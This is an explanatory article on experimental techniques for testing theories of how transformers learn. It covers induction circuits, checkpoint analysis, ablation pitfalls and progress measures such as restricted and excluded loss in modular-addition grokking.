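# Experimental techniques for testing predictions about how transformers learn

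## What theories of transformer training predict, and what a test needs

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence and predicts what comes next; today's large language models are transformers. Engineers choose the network's layout, but the procedures it runs arise in training, when an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights to improve its predictions. Theories of training dynamics describe this process mathematically, and may predict which internal mechanism a transformer will acquire, in what order the mechanism's parts will appear, how long that will take and which training examples drive it. To test these predictions, researchers examine the insides of transformers partway through training, or interfere with the training and measure what changes.

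### The parts of a transformer

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single characters. The network turns each token into a vector called its embedding and usually adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum begins the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers add to the stream instead of replacing it, a later layer can use what an earlier layer added.

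Attention heads move information between positions. Each head has four weight matrices: query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). For the token at position t, the head computes a score for every position s up to and including t,

score(t, s) = (Q xₜ) · (K xₛ),

where xₜ and xₛ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. The head then takes the vectors O V xₛ, averages them according to those shares and adds the result to the stream at t. Query-key matching therefore settles where a head reads from, and value-output copying settles what it carries over. Most transformers also contain feed-forward layers, which transform the vector at each position without reading from any other. A last matrix turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

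The loss measures how bad the network's predictions are. For each weight, gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly (the gradient), then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight with no gradient does not change, so a part of the network cannot learn until the rest of the network makes it useful. Researchers track training with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved along the way.

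### The induction circuit

A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-studied example is the induction circuit, which researchers at Anthropic first described in two-layer transformers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues then studied it across the training of 34 models in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

In the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the letters are items and the digits are their labels. The pairing changes from one sequence to the next, so the model cannot have memorised that A goes with 0 and has to get the label for the final A from the prompt. This is in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt to improve predictions without changing the weights. The alternative, in-weights learning, means storing associations from the training data in the weights.

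The first layer contains a previous-token head, which copies information from each token to the token after it. At the 0, query-key matching selects the previous position, and value-output copying writes a transformed copy of A into the stream. The stream there now holds both the 0 and a mark that A came before it. The 1 gets a mark for B in the same way. In the second layer, the induction head's query at the final A matches the mark at the 0, so the head copies the 0 forward, and the output matrix gives that label a high probability. A head that matched on the tokens themselves would attend to the first A and copy A instead of the label.

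This is a small case of composition, in which one layer uses what another layer has produced. Before the first layer runs, the 0 and the final A have no information in common, so the second layer could not match them on its own. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, trained ordinary transformers on sequences of characters in which a few trigger characters each had a fixed successor, drawn anew for every sequence. A two-layer model predicted those successors with over 99% accuracy when the triggers stayed the same throughout training, while a one-layer model reached around 55%. Longer chains follow the same pattern. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, place the task in a family that also includes k-hop induction, where the model looks up a token's successor, then that token's successor,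 and so on.

Composition also makes learning harder to explain, because on this task the marks are useful only if a second head reads them, and that head has no clear signal to match until the marks exist.

### Five kinds of prediction

One kind of prediction concerns the structure of the final weights. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), a group that overlaps with that of the 2026 paper, analysed item-label sequences in a simplified two-layer transformer with 28D² weights, where D is the length of the item and label vectors. They proved that, under their assumptions, 19 numbers describe all of those weights at every moment of training. The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors together leaves the statistics of the data unchanged, so it must leave the average gradient unchanged too. The only matrices that every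 such rotation leaves unchanged are multiples of the identity and of the fixed matrix that links an item's position to its label's. In simulations only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and together they form an induction circuit: α makes each label attend to the item before it, β makes the final item attend to the label with the matching mark, and γ passes the retrieved label to the output.

Muşat and colleagues proved that when only α, β and γ can learn, γ is learned first, then β, then α, the reverse of the order in which the circuit uses them. An untrained attention layer spreads its attention evenly, so it returns an average of the whole context. With N pairs in the context, the right label's share of that average is on the order of 1/N, which is enough for the output weights to start learning. Once they have, attending more to the right label reduces the loss. The second layer has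 a weak signal for finding that label, because even an untrained first layer mixes some of each item into the label after it. In A 0 B 1 A, for example, A makes up half of the untrained first layer's output at the 0 but only a quarter at the 1. The first layer's attention sharpens last, when both later steps can already use its output. Bietti and colleagues had found the same last-to-first tendency two years earlier in a differently simplified model.

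Theories also predict the time or threshold of formation. In the 2025 analysis, the output weights take time proportional to N, and the two attention layers take time proportional to N². When N is large, doubling the number of pairs should therefore roughly quadruple the formation time. The proof gives the growth rate but not the constant, so a single training run cannot test the prediction.

Other claims are about which parts depend on each other during learning. Muşat and colleagues hypothesised that the other 16 numbers do not help α, β and γ grow. When they trained the model without those 16, the three grew along much the same course, slightly faster if anything. Parts can also interfere with each other. In a three-layer transformer with one head per layer, any two layers can contain an induction circuit. According to the 2026 paper by Muşat and colleagues, the circuit in layers 1 and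 2 and the circuit in layers 1 and 3 share a first-layer head and cooperate, while the circuit in layers 2 and 3 competes with both.

The last kind of prediction is about which data drive formation, and the 2026 paper makes an unusually exact one. Let r be the share of predictions that start from a token too rare to memorise, and let u be the share of common-token cases in which something other than the token's usual partner follows. The model first memorises the common pairs, which cover all the other cases. Those cases then send almost no gradient to the induction circuit, so its learning signal shrinks to r + (1 − r)u of its former size. With 10% rare tokens and 10% unusual continuations, that is 0.19. Repetition strengthens the signal by a factor of about b when the relevant pair occurs b times in a context full of irrelevant pairs.

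### What the theories leave out

The proofs behind these predictions concern simplified models. A simulation of the simplified model that matches the theory is good evidence that the derivation is right, but a standard transformer may still behave differently. How serious this concern is depends on the simplification.

Merging the query and key matrices is the best-documented case. The attention score depends on Q and K only through their product, so theorists often replace the pair with one matrix. A merged head can compute anything the original could, but it learns differently. Suppose two numbers k and q set a score through their product m = kq. If gradient descent would move m at rate g when it adjusts m directly, it moves the product at rate (k² + q²)g when it adjusts k and q separately, so a pair that starts near zero hardly moves at first. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training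 Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, studied this effect in attention without the softmax, on a task in which the model infers a linear rule from examples in the prompt. With merged matrices and small initial weights, the loss barely falls for a stretch (a plateau), then drops abruptly once. With separate matrices in their simplest form, the loss drops once for each dimension of the input, with plateaus between the drops. They saw both patterns with softmax attention as well.

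A theory that predicts one phase change (a fast drop in loss or rise in ability after a plateau) could thus pass a test on the merged model but fail one on the form that practitioners use. The effect of merging depends on the set-up, though. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024), which also studies linear attention, reports similar training curves for the two forms when data are scarce, and similar final weights when data are plentiful. Merging remains common. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) keeps the merged matrix even though it cites the finding that the trajectories differ markedly.

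A more basic problem with assuming staged training, in which components learn one after another instead of together, is that the assumption can already contain the result the theory is meant to prove. Bietti and colleagues proved that three gradient steps can build the induction circuit, first on the second layer's output matrix, then on its key-query matrix, then on the first layer's key-query matrix. The theorem shows that this order works, but they relied on experiments to show that a transformer free to change all its weights at once would follow it. According to Musat and colleagues, most theory before their 2026 paper assumed staged training of some kind. They drop that assumption, but they keep merged key-query matrices and fixed value-output maps, and they assume orthogonal embeddings, so that no token resembles another.

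Many proofs also assume that weights start at zero or very close to it. Muşat and colleagues defended the zero start in 2025 as an approximation to small random values. This may be fair for predicting final structure, but the difference matters more for timing. In the merged model of Zhang and colleagues, the length of the plateau grows with ln(1/w), where w is the initial size of the weights, and a model that starts at exactly zero never leaves the plateau. A zero start also hides the role of chance. In the three-layer transformer with three possible induction circuits, the random initial weights decide which circuit wins, and a large initial value for a weight outside a circuit can favour that circuit. The 2026 framework does not need a zero start, but Muşat and colleagues prove only that weights which already have the predicted structure keep it. Their evidence that randomly initialised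 weights move towards that structure is experimental.

Theorists also simplify the analysis by assuming infinite data, so that each training step uses the gradient averaged over every possible example. The symmetry arguments hold exactly only for that average. A real training step uses a finite batch, and random variation in which examples it contains pushes the weights away from the predicted form.

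In a standard transformer, feed-forward layers may compete with attention to learn from the data, and models without those layers leave this out. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) keeps a feed-forward matrix in a one-layer model, and in its analysis that matrix stores a misleading association from the data before the value matrix has learned its part. A prediction about learning order derived from attention alone cannot include this step. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (2024) includes a feed-forward layer and layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors, but it uses special forms of both and leaves the standard versions to future work.

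The 2025 group found some direct evidence that the simplified picture carries over. They trained an attention-only transformer with separate key and query matrices, and its weights showed the expected pattern with some noise. This supports the prediction about final structure, which is probably the prediction that depends least on the path training takes. The result provides little evidence about the N² law or the learning order.

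A test in a standard transformer first needs a quantity that exists there. In the 2025 proof, α counts as formed when it passes 1/2, but a standard transformer has no α. An experimenter has to substitute something measurable, such as the share of attention that a head gives to the previous token, and choose a threshold before looking at the result. *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* takes a similar approach. It derives exact dynamics for linear models, conjectures that they extend to non-linear ones, and checks the conjecture there with measures taken from the theory, including the changing rank of the weights. The loss alone often can't distinguish two theories, because they could disagree about the mechanism and both fit the loss curve. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) reports that changing the learning rate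 of the query-key weights relative to the output-value weights produces clearly different attention patterns while predictive performance stays similar.

### Present, needed, or responsible

Suppose a researcher suspects that a trained transformer uses an induction circuit. It helps to separate three questions, because they call for different experiments.

Olsson and colleagues test whether the mechanism is present in the final model by observing how its attention heads behave. They feed the model a random token sequence that repeats, and count a head as an induction head if it attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one (prefix matching) and raises the probability of the token it attends to (copying). In small models, where the weight matrices are still readable, inspecting the weights shows the mechanism in more detail.

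The usual way to test whether the final model needs a component is ablation, which means removing or overwriting the component's output to see what depends on it. A head can meet both behavioural criteria and still be unnecessary if another component supplies the same answer.

Ablating a mechanism in the finished model cannot show whether its formation caused the change in the loss or the new ability during training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that ablating a head establishes only that the model needs it at that checkpoint. Components can also change roles during training. The survey describes cases in which different heads take over an algorithm that itself persists, and others in which induction heads turn into heads of another type. A head could therefore have caused an early drop in the loss but be unnecessary by the end, or be essential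 at the end without having contributed to the drop. To test for causation, an experimenter has to intervene on the mechanism's formation, by blocking it, speeding it up or changing what it depends on, and compare the result with an otherwise identical run.

Induction heads form in the same narrow window of training in which in-context learning improves. Olsson and colleagues (2022) supplemented this correlation with evidence from architectural changes and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with feed-forward layers, and medium and correlational for large models.

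## Following a circuit through saved checkpoints

To follow a circuit through training, researchers first choose the circuit and the behaviour it should explain, and define a score for how fully the circuit has formed. At each saved checkpoint, they compute the score, measure the behaviour, and ablate the circuit to see how much the behaviour depends on it. If the circuit produces the behaviour, its score should rise before the behaviour improves or along with it, and ablation should begin to impair the behaviour at about the same time.

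If the behaviour improves well before the score rises, something else must have caused the early improvement. If they rise together, the evidence is weaker, because both may have a common cause.

Testing a theory that predicts the order in which a circuit's parts form requires a separate score for each part. Muşat and colleagues derived a last-to-first order. To test it, an experimenter would track how strongly the second layer's output raises the retrieved label, how much of the second layer's attention falls on the right label, and how much of the first layer's attention falls on the previous token. If previous-token attention sharpened first, that would count against the theory.

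### The induction score

For induction heads, the usual score is an average of attention shares. The researcher feeds the model N random tokens and then the same N tokens again. At position i in the second copy, the current token first occurred at position i − N, so an induction head should attend to position i − N + 1. Let a(i, j) be the share of attention that the head gives to position j from position i. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, define the induction score as

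I = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i = N + 1, …, 2N − 1.

In the sequence A B C D A B C D, where N = 4, the second A should attend to the first B (position 5 to position 2), the second B to the first C, and the second C to the first D. The formula leaves out the last D because the token after the first D already belongs to the second copy. If the three attention shares are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is their average, 2.4 / 3 = 0.8.

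A head that spreads its attention evenly gives these positions 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7, an average of about 0.17, so an untrained head looks partly formed on such a short sequence. Bajaj and colleagues use N = 1,000, where evenly spread attention scores about 0.0007. A previous-token head and a head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token both score zero on the short example.

Random tokens matter because in ordinary text a head could attend to the right position just because the word there plausibly comes next. The score still measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues found a few heads in their larger models that attend to the right token and then lower its probability, so they test copying separately.

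### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's loss on the 500th token of a text and its loss on the 50th. A model that uses context well should do better on the later token. In models with more than one layer, this advantage grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Nats are the units of a loss that uses natural logarithms, and an advantage of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times as much probability as the correct 50th token, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed in the same window, as did over 75% of the final in-context learning.

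They also looked at which predictions changed. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" the first time it followed "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head would make this mistake, so the example links the change to induction more specifically than a general improvement could.

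The timing evidence has several weaknesses, most of which Olsson and colleagues point out. The models might be learning at this point to compose layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. The in-context learning score is also a difference between two losses, so it can stay at 0.4 while both losses fall and the mechanism behind it changes. This makes the argument stronger for the transition than for the end of training. Each of the 34 models was trained only once, and those that shared a dataset saw the same examples in the same order, so they provide fewer than 34 independent tests. However, a second set of small models, trained only on books, went through the same transition.

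For the small models, Olsson and colleagues also ablated attention heads at every checkpoint. They ran the intact model and recorded all its attention patterns, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every other head forced to keep its recorded pattern. This isolates what the head contributes to the content that later heads carry forward. However, it hides most of what a previous-token head does, because that head matters by changing where the induction head attends, and the recorded pattern keeps the induction head attending to the right place.

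In the small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change until the end of training. Ablating most of the other heads made the in-context learning score larger. Olsson and colleagues' explanation is that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge of the language or from the context, so damaging the model's general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute.

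Feed-forward layers make such ablations harder to interpret, which is why Olsson and colleagues rate their evidence lower for models that have them. Without those layers, the heads' contributions to the output are very nearly additive, so removing one head shows how much it contributed. A feed-forward layer can combine the outputs of several heads. Removing a head may then disrupt neurons that did not depend on its information, or have little effect because the layer can use another head's output instead. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, where the compute required grows faster than model size.

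To intervene on how induction heads form, researchers have to change the training run. For example, they can use an architecture that lets the heads form earlier. With such an architecture, in-context learning also came earlier. They can also use training data that give the heads less to learn from.

### Heads change while the algorithm persists

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed circuits over a much longer stretch of training. They looked for circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Pythia is a family of open language models, each trained on 300 billion tokens and released with 154 checkpoints. One of the tasks was indirect object identification, in which the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

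At each checkpoint, the researchers estimated how much every connection mattered to the task, then searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. To test a candidate circuit, they replaced the activity on all other connections with activity from a misleading prompt, such as one where Mary gives John the drink. If the model still answered "Mary", the circuit was enough to do the task.

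Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, in line with the earlier result. Name-mover heads, which copy the correct name to the output, appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, just before or while the models learned the task. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not form these heads any sooner. On the names task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned fastest, while the 6.9 and 12 billion models learned about as slowly as the 160 million one.

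The heads' functions changed during training. In the 160-million-weight model, one head became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. The model's main successor head, which promotes the next item in a series such as days or numbers, faded late in training while another head took on the same role. Performance stayed stable throughout, but a researcher who tracked one head by its position in the network could have concluded that the circuit had disappeared.

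Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm survived these changes. They first worked out the steps of the names circuit at the end of training. Some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from it, and name-movers copy the name that remains. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the relevant heads by the effect of ablating everything that could feed into that step. The ratios stayed mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer, and they didn't shift suddenly when individual heads changed roles.

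This is good evidence that the final algorithm was in place for most of training. But the test covers only checkpoints where all the head types were already present, so it can't show how the algorithm formed. All the models come from one family and were trained on the same data, and the tasks are easy enough for small models to solve. Tigges and colleagues expect that results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution.

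### Tracking features instead of heads

If heads swap roles between checkpoints, following the information they write into the residual stream may work better than following the heads themselves. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into features, which are directions that each tend to represent one thing, such as plural nouns. Autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint produce features that are hard to match up. A crosscoder instead learns one shared set of features for several checkpoints, with separate weights for converting between activity and features at each checkpoint.

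In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion weights each. They chose checkpoints around shifts in grammatical ability or internal activity. In Pythia, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens.

To find when a feature mattered, they estimated its indirect effect, IE: how much the model's preference for the correct verb would weaken if the feature were absent. They then turned each feature's effects into shares across checkpoints,

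RelIE(c) = |IE(c)| / (sum of |IE| over all the checkpoints compared).

A feature for the word "woman" had 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 of its total effect at the checkpoints for 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, while a feature for prepositions had nearly all of its effect at the last checkpoint. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models move from features tied to particular tokens towards more general grammatical ones.

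RelIE compares a feature's importance across checkpoints but doesn't measure the size of its effect. A feature with a tiny effect at one checkpoint and none at the others gets a share of 1 at that checkpoint, which is one reason to select features with large effects first, as Bayazit and colleagues do. RelIE also uses absolute values, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another would look equally important at both.

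Researchers can also date a concept by finding when a small part of the model's activity becomes enough to keep its predictions intact. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, split the activity at a layer into components and learned a mask that keeps as few of them as possible. They then ran the rest of the model on the masked activity, using text they had not used to choose the mask.

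The result depended heavily on what the mask had to preserve. Across seven models, masks chosen to reproduce the activity kept a median of 73.0% of the component budget. Masks chosen to preserve the model's predictions kept 6.6% and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. These smaller masks reproduced the activity barely better than a constant average would. Researchers who follow the largest changes in a model's activity could therefore spend most of their effort on changes that hardly affect its predictions.

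Even if these components are sufficient, they may not be necessary. Because the target is the checkpoint's own predictions, a mask can be sufficient early in training even when those predictions are poor.

### Two-hop composition

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) uses checkpoints to study how a transformer combines facts stored in its weights. If a model has learned that Ann works for Borel and that Borel is based in Lyon, answering "In which city is Ann's employer based?" takes two hops, from Ann to Borel and from Borel to Lyon. The training data contained single facts and some of the two-hop questions that follow from them. The model fitted this data fairly early but answered new two-hop questions correctly only after much more training. Such delayed generalisation is called grokking.

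The checkpoints suggested that a different mechanism had taken over. In the late model, the lower layers found the intermediate entity (Borel) and the upper layers used it to look up the second fact. Interventions on the model's internal states showed that the final answer depended much more on the intermediate entity after grokking than before. The early model had apparently memorised the answers to whole questions.

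This account could also explain why the model persistently failed to combine facts that had never appeared in a two-hop training question, even though it could recall each fact separately. The second lookup happens in the upper layers, so the second fact has to be stored there, but training doesn't lead the model to store it there unless a two-hop question uses it. Sharing weights between the lower and upper layers should help, because facts stored in the lower layers are then also available in the upper ones. Weight sharing did improve generalisation to these combinations.

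Retraining the model with shared weights tests the explanation more directly than the checkpoints could, because it changes the supposed cause. The test isn't decisive, because sharing weights also leaves the model fewer separate weights for memorising, which could itself favour general solutions.

### Gaps between checkpoints

Pythia's developers saved checkpoints at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, then at every multiple of 1,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000 correspond to about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. Induction heads form in this range. If a previous-token head forms at step 1,200 and an induction head at step 1,700, both are absent at step 1,000 and present at step 2,000, so the checkpoints don't show which formed first.

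Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, reports that previous-token and induction circuits form within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training in three models with about a billion active weights, one of them from Pythia. A Pythia run has four saved checkpoints in that range. The dates also depend on the threshold. Xu counts an induction head as formed when it gives its target at least 50 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly, but requires 100 times for a previous-token head, so one head of each type with identical growth curves would get different dates.

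The same problem affects the larger models in Olsson and colleagues' study. They had 200 snapshots of each small model, one every 50 steps, but only 14 or 15 of each large one, with the number of steps doubling between snapshots. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a single doubling. As Olsson and colleagues acknowledge, two changes coinciding at that resolution isn't very surprising. Testing claims about the order of changes within the window requires a run with closely spaced checkpoints.

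When a behaviour appears also depends on how the model turns its internal state into words, so dense checkpoints do not solve every timing problem. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) show that the output matrix reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through Pythia's training, overlapping with the period when induction heads form. After "The keys to the cabinet", the billion-weight Pythia model at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher probability than "are". When they passed the same internal state through the output matrix from the end of training, "are" had the higher probability.

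They then trained small models that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. When it learned faster, the models' answers reflected what their internal states already encoded sooner, and the final loss hardly changed. Each setting was run only once, but the result means a circuit can exist for some time before it is visible in the model's behaviour. This delay affects ablation results and any head score that passes through the output matrix, but not the induction score, which uses attention alone.

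### Different seeds, different heads

Two runs with the same design and data can still differ in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and other random parts of training. Xu trained a model with 51 million weights six times on simple stories, mixed with occasional sequences that required it to recall a code word from earlier in the text. All six models learned to recall the code word, but each used different attention heads.

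Head positions in one run are therefore a poor guide to those in another, so a comparison across seeds has to identify heads by what they do. The number of runs matters even more for predictions about time. If formation time varies by a factor of two between seeds, a single run at each context length can't distinguish an N² law from a weaker dependence. The seed can also determine which mechanism forms, as it does for the competing induction circuits in a three-layer transformer.

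### Errors in ablation

Ablating one head at a time can miss a circuit with redundant heads. Suppose the right answer wins if the heads raise its score by at least 3, and two heads each raise it by 4. Removing either head leaves the answer correct, but removing both makes the model fail, so both heads would look unimportant if each were tested alone.

Removing heads as a group avoids this. In one of Xu's six models, removing four heads together cut accuracy on the code-word task from about 0.96 to about 0.20. Removing four other heads from the same layer left accuracy unchanged, so the drop depended on which heads were removed. Bajaj and colleagues removed induction heads cumulatively from models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They gave each model a list of 500 random words, repeated one of them, and measured the probability the model assigned to the word that had followed its first occurrence.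 In the chat version of Qwen, that probability fell from 0.0042 with the top induction head removed to 0.0014 with ten removed and 0.0001 with thirty.

Removing random heads instead often made the models more likely to repeat the next word of the list. Olsson and colleagues similarly saw in-context learning increase when they ablated other heads. This suggests that some heads normally compete with induction, and it means zero is not always the right baseline for an ablation effect.

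Some ablations fail to remove the intended head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found such an error in existing code for GPT-2 small. Each layer of this model joins the results of its 12 heads and multiplies them by an output matrix, which mixes them. The faulty code zeroed a head-sized slice of the layer's output after this mixing, so it removed a small piece of every head. The correct method zeroes the head's own result before the mixing.

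On a copying task similar to the induction test, the two methods' effects had a correlation of only 0.057 across heads, and their lists of the five most important heads had no heads in common. Huang found the same disagreement in a smaller related model. A checkpoint study with this error could produce a smooth curve for every head and still be measuring the wrong quantity.

The choice of metric can also distort the result. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right and none of the arithmetic ones. An ablation cannot lower an accuracy of zero, and when accuracy is near 100%, it may make the model much less confident without changing its answers. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can change in both cases.

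This matters especially early in training. While a model still fails a task, no ablation can reduce its accuracy, so every head will seem to become important just when the behaviour appears. Low accuracy can also be a problem in finished models. Xu's billion-weight models solved only 1% to 5% of the artificial induction sequences before any ablation, so ablating a head could lower their accuracy only slightly.

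As a last check, Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples and compared them with other heads on the remaining half. Removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for randomly chosen heads and 0.051 for other heads in the same layers. The effect was clearly real, but less clearly specific to copying. The gap between the five heads' effects on copying and on arithmetic was only weakly distinguishable from the same gap for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a larger run (p = 0.274).

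Three of the five heads are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads in the usual sense, which match against information written by a head in an earlier layer. They may prepare information that many tasks need. An ablation curve for those heads could therefore rise along with copying ability even if the induction circuit formed at a different time.

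## Progress measures that detect learning while the loss is flat

Ablation reveals little about a circuit while the model still fails the task, but a progress measure can be useful at this stage. It is a quantity computed at successive checkpoints that tracks the growth of a mechanism, often before behaviour changes. During a loss plateau, it can help show whether training is steadily building a solution or searching randomly and has not yet found one.

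### Hidden progress on sparse parities

The idea comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022), which studied a task where finding part of the answer does not improve accuracy. Each input is a string of n random values, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of them, and the network has to learn which k. If the label is x₁x₂x₃, a guess based on x₁x₂ is right half the time, no better than a guess based on irrelevant values. Most of the networks in the paper, including a simplified transformer, stayed near chance for a long time and then improved abruptly.

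Three results suggest that training was not a random search, although a random search would also produce a plateau followed by a jump. If every step had the same chance of finding the answer, runs would be most likely to succeed in the first steps, but none of a million runs succeeded near the start. Runs that began from the same weights but saw different examples took similar amounts of time. Widening the network eventually stopped making it faster, although a wider network should have been able to search more places at once.

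Barak and colleagues explain the plateau by showing that the gradient distinguishes relevant inputs from irrelevant ones before the loss falls. Suppose there are five random values, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. A single neuron adds up all five and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the loss is minus the label times the output, the average gradient step raises the weights of the two relevant values by 3/16 of the learning rate and lowers the other three by 1/16. This neuron can't compute the label, but from the first step its weights differ according to which values matter. The gap between the two kinds of gradient shrinks as the number of values grows. When the label is the product of k out of n values, detecting the gap takes on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ examples.

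Their progress measure follows from this account. It is the largest change in any weight since the start of training,

ρ(t) = maxᵢ |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|.

Barak and colleagues measured how far a network's weights moved as it learned a parity, and found that this measure grew gradually while the loss and accuracy stayed flat. Weights move in any training run, so this growth alone would prove little, but they also showed that such a measure can distinguish a network learning a parity from one trained on noise.

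In an idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums together, steady growth of the relevant weights provably produces a plateau in the error. The gradient for each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, so each grows slowly until the others have grown. When k is at least 3 and the inputs are long, the network spends almost all of training with an error of 49% or more. The parts of the induction circuit depend on each other in a similar way.

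### The algorithm behind modular addition

Barak and colleagues could use a theory of the gradient to decide what to measure, but most tasks have no such theory. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues instead worked out how a fully trained transformer solved its task, then used what they found to define measures for earlier checkpoints.

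Their one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113, in which the sum starts again from 0 after 112. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. The model soon got every training pair right, but it generalised to the other pairs only after around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), an example of the grokking also seen in the two-hop experiments.

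The finished model turns addition into rotation. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding represents the inputs a and b by the sines and cosines of the angles wa and wb. The attention and feed-forward layers combine these using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. The output weights then give each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

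A single frequency would barely separate some wrong answers from the correct one. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. The model used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. If all five are weighted equally and their scores are added, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

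The evidence for this algorithm is unusually complete. Sums of the predicted cosines explained 95% of the variance in the model's scores. Removing any one key frequency from the scores raised the loss considerably, while keeping only the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the ten directions that carry the five sines and five cosines from the feed-forward layer's activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the loss from giving all 113 answers equal probability (ln 113, or about 4.73).

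### Restricted and excluded loss

Let Lₜ be the scores that the model at checkpoint t gives to every answer for every pair. A Fourier transform splits these scores into waves in a and b, which gives

Lₜ = Cₜ + Kₜ + Mₜ,

where Cₜ does not depend on the pair, Kₜ contains the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, and Mₜ is everything else. The two measures are then

restricted loss(t) = loss of (Cₜ + Kₜ),

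excluded loss(t) = loss of (Cₜ + Mₜ) on the training pairs.

A model that memorises has to store thousands of unrelated answers, which spreads its scores over all frequencies, so deleting five of them does little damage. A model that uses only the trigonometric algorithm has nothing left after the deletion. The two pure cases would therefore produce these curves:

| Curve | Pure memorisation | Pure generalisation |
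|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls to near zero | falls to near zero |
| Test loss | stays high | falls to near zero |
| Restricted loss | stays high | falls to near zero |
| Excluded loss | falls to near zero | stays at about 4.73 |

The losses in the real run resembled the first column at the start and the second by the end. Nanda and colleagues divide the run into three phases. During memorisation, the first 1,400 epochs, the training and excluded losses fell while the test and restricted losses stayed high. During circuit formation, from epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the training and test losses were flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. During cleanup, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the test loss dropped suddenly.

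The jump in test performance therefore came after the model had formed the circuit. In the middle phase, both solutions contributed to the scores. They agreed on the training pairs, but on unseen pairs the memorised solution added arbitrary scores that could outweigh the correct answer. The trigonometric solution needs smaller weights, so weight decay gradually removed the memorised one. In line with this, the sum of the squared weights fell throughout circuit formation and then more sharply during cleanup, and the models didn't grok without weight decay or some other regularisation.

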